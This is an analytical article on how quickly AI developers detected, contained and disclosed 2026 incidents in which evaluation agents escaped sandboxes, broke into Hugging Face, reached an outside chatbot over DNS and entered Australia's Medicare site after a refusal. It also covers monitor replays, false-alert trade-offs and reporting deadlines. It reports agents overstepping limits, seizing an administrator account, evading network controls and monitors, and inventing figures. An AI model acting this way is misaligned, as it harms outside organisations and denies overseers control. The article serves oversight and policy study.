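The alert of 19 July arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

The monitor had already flagged the agents' activity, but they kept working while the alert was being verified. After 2 hours and 40 minutes, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Later in the delay, they took control of the machine running their container and created an administrator account, which OpenAI deleted about eight hours after it was created.

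OpenAI has since set tighter time limits for responding to alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. Under these limits, staff would have paused the agents of 19 July by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

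That calculation assumes responders would have known what to pause, but the alert concerned unusual use of internal accounts, and OpenAI connected it to ExploitGym only later. The company is now building tools to stop every run of a given evaluation, task or agent type at once. These would make a broad pause easier when nobody yet knows which run is responsible.

### What OpenAI's replay can show

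OpenAI later ran the recorded behaviour from the incident through its expanded monitors. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports.

This is good evidence that coverage mattered, because the same behaviour that went unnoticed in July triggers an alert when suitable monitors are running. Thirty hours is more than five times as long as OpenAI took to begin stopping the evaluation on 19 July, so a similar response would probably have come in time.

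The replay is much weaker evidence about whether the system would catch the next incident. OpenAI had studied this incident closely and acknowledges that hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour. Even if the company had chosen the incident at random and never looked at it before, catching one out of one would show with 95% confidence only that recall was above 5%. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring system, but before it was expanded.

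The replay also does not measure false alerts. A monitor that flagged every ExploitGym run would have caught the escape just as quickly, and OpenAI has not said how many harmless runs its monitors would flag at the same settings. The replay does not test how reviewers would respond to an alert, either. Staff saw a true alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue, and they might have done the same after an alert on 9 July.

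Even the 30-minute figure depends on what counts as the escape. In OpenAI's chronology, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face. If the replayed alert came only a little more than 30 hours before the leak, it came on the evening of 9 July, nearly two days after agents first reached the internet. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI measured the 30 minutes from a later escape that night, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine and got past the network controls.

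A more informative test would hide the recording among harmless evaluations and send the alerts to reviewers who didn't know which one was real. Researchers similarly hide simulated outbreaks in hospital data.

### The September alert

On 20 September, an agent in a training run used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. The expanded system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human review began three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.

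OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment, a far larger response than stopping one run. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covered the account OpenAI had published by 25 September. OpenAI therefore publicly disclosed the incident within five days of its start.

This case is better evidence than the replay because the monitors had to work on live traffic and the reviewers did not know the answer. But it is only one success, and OpenAI chose to publicise it.

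### Government websites and other late discoveries

Other incidents came to light much more slowly. OpenAI had asked an agent to summarise public data on medical spending. When the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked one route, the agent got in by another. This reportedly happened in June. OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Public disclosure of this and similar cases began on 23 September, according to The Indian Express.

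Arora, the Monash academic, argues that a monitor should have treated a refusal followed by another attempt as a red flag. But agents also retry for innocent reasons, such as a broken link. Suppose that in the running example, 90% of incidents and 5% of harmless sessions include a retry after a refusal. Each day, an alert for every such retry would catch nine incidents and raise 50,000 false alerts. The sign is useful, but a monitor needs to combine it with others, such as whether the site belongs to a government or holds personal data.

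OpenAI is now searching 50 petabytes of past data for further cases, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has warned over 100 organisations about potential unauthorised activity before confirming every case. This gives them time to change passwords and check their own logs, although some will probably find that nothing happened.

OpenAI also took a long time to disclose some less serious cases. In mid-September, it published six examples of unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates the company discovered them. In one case, a model answering a question about earnings in a California county used somebody's exposed credential without permission and then invented the figures. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, about 16 weeks before it told the public. It disclosed two other cases about ten weeks and five weeks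 after discovering them.

OpenAI used to collect several cases before publishing. It now intends to publish soon after observing a problem, even if the fix is not finished.

Less is known about the other developers. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes three incidents, found by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July and that the evaluations dated back to April. The oldest case may therefore have taken three to four months to become public. The Indian Express reports that Google and Meta have admitted that agents tried to gain access beyond their remit, but gives no dates.

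The next table puts these delays side by side. For Hugging Face, it counts from the first leak to OpenAI's alert.

| Incident | Start to first signal | First signal to confirmation or containment | Confirmation to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 8 days | 5.5 hours until OpenAI began stopping the runs; 1 day to attribution | 1 day |
| Contact with an outside chatbot (OpenAI) | Up to 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours until the run stopped | Up to 5 days |
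| Australian Medicare access (OpenAI) | 1–3 months | Unknown | 10–40 days from discovery to telling the government |
| Use of an exposed credential (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | About 16 weeks from discovery |
| Three unauthorised accesses (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; 3–4 months in total for the oldest |
| Unauthorised access attempts (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What caused the longest delays

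In the Hugging Face attack, gaps in monitoring coverage caused far more delay than attribution or disclosure. If the replay is right, suitable monitors would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach instead of eight days after it, a gain of over nine days. Disclosure took only a day. Perfect attribution could have saved about one day counting from OpenAI's own alert, or four days counting from Hugging Face's announcement, but the attack was over by then.

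The misjudged warnings delayed the response even more than the missing monitors did. OpenAI could have begun its full response 22 days earlier if it had understood the June alert, and 54 days earlier if the team that noticed the agents in May had alerted the right people. These figures are upper limits, since nobody in May could have known what the agents would do in July. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to stop a run.

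In the Medicare case, most of the known delay came before OpenAI learned of the access. It isn't clear whether the agent's activity was unmonitored or whether a monitor checked it and missed the incident. Wider monitoring would help only if the activity was unmonitored. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, and said in November that it monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings.

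For the six examples published in September, the longest measurable delay was in disclosure. These cases did not need an emergency announcement, but other developers could have checked their own models for the same behaviour during the 16-week delay.

None of the published timelines shows a true alert waiting behind a queue of false ones, but companies rarely publish how long their queues are. A team used to false alarms may also dismiss a true one, as perhaps happened in June. False alarms also affect when alerts can page staff. In August, OpenAI described a system in which the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, but in October false alarms still limited paging outside frontier training to working hours at best.

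Such a limit could have mattered in July. The first leak from Hugging Face came at 9:38 p.m. San Francisco time on a Friday. If an alert had gone out then and waited until 9 a.m. on Monday, it would have reached staff 59 hours later, after the agents had downloaded Hugging Face's source code. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that gaps in monitoring and misunderstood warnings were the main causes of late detection. But this evidence comes from only a handful of incidents, nearly all at one company, and includes only those that were discovered and made public.

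### Reporting deadlines

Incident reporting laws mostly deal with the last of these delays. They have to allow enough time to check that a report is right, but not so much that it arrives too late to be useful.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | As above, plus 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
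| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| S. 5601, a bill in the US Senate | 72 hours (proposed) |

The deadlines in the EU's voluntary code of practice run from the moment a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, so a developer that detects incidents slowly can still meet them all. OpenAI learned of its model's involvement on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. The company went public on 21 July, well within that limit but ten days after the attack began.

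If reporting deadlines started earlier, the reports would contain much less information. Under a 72-hour limit starting from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, 11 days before the breach. But its staff believed at that time that the evaluation could safely continue. OpenAI might have reported only that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service in an unexpected way.

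A rule that required companies to report every alert would also overwhelm the regulator. The company in the running example would file about 1,000 reports a day, of which 0.9% would be true. If it reported only the alerts its AI investigator confirmed, it would file about ten a day, nearly all true, but would leave out one or two real incidents that its monitoring had missed or dismissed.

Reporting in stages avoids part of this trade-off. Under the EU code, developers are expected to submit a short initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They can say in the first report that the cause is uncertain. This works best if developers can withdraw a mistaken report without penalty, because otherwise they have a reason to wait until they are sure.

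The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act covers serious incidents that have caused harm, not near misses, so the warnings of May and June would not have counted. The Next Web reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the July attack, a model OpenAI never intended to release.

California's definition includes one kind of event that need not have caused harm yet, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. But the state's definition of loss of control requires death or injury, so an agent that breaks into another company without hurting anybody may fall outside it. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

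The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would require reports only of certain events that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack, however, began in a structured test. The mismatch may be because the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew of the attack.

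Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. Sidhu and colleagues observe that established high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A confidential report about the message board in May could have prompted other developers to check whether their agents were communicating in the same way.

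### Mean time to detection

Companies could also report how quickly they find incidents in general. Security teams often use mean time to detection, which is the average detection delay over all the incidents they know about:

mean time to detection = sum of (time of first signal − time of start) / number of incidents.

Three of the OpenAI incidents have enough dates for a rough calculation. The delays were at most 15 minutes for the outside chatbot, about eight days for Hugging Face and about 60 days for Medicare (the middle of the possible range). The mean is 23 days and the median is eight. If the Hugging Face incident began with the events of 26 May, which a team noticed at around the same time, the mean falls to 20 days and the median to a day or less. These averages are hard to interpret unless every company uses the same rule for when an incident starts. Sidhu and colleagues propose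 common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template, which could include such a rule.

The mean also leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so a company that searches its old records will look worse than one that doesn't. Every case from June that OpenAI discovers in its 50 petabytes will raise its average. A regulator that rewarded a low mean would discourage this kind of search. Reporting incidents by the month they began, and updating old months as new cases emerge, would reduce the problem.

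A company that calculated its mean detection time only from its monitors' alerts would leave out the incidents they missed, which are often the slowest to detect. In July, for example, alerts alone would not have shown that Hugging Face found the attack first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered production incidents in general, so the share for dangerous activity may differ.

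A company can shorten its mean time to detection by lowering its threshold and flagging more activity, so it should also report the number of false alerts over the same period, its coverage and its average verification delay. Suppose the company in the running example cut its mean time to detection from 60 minutes to 40 but doubled its false alerts to 2,000 a day. Its 22 reviewers can check about 1,056 alerts a day, so the queue would grow by roughly 950 alerts a day, and within an hour or so the extra waiting would cancel the 20 minutes gained.
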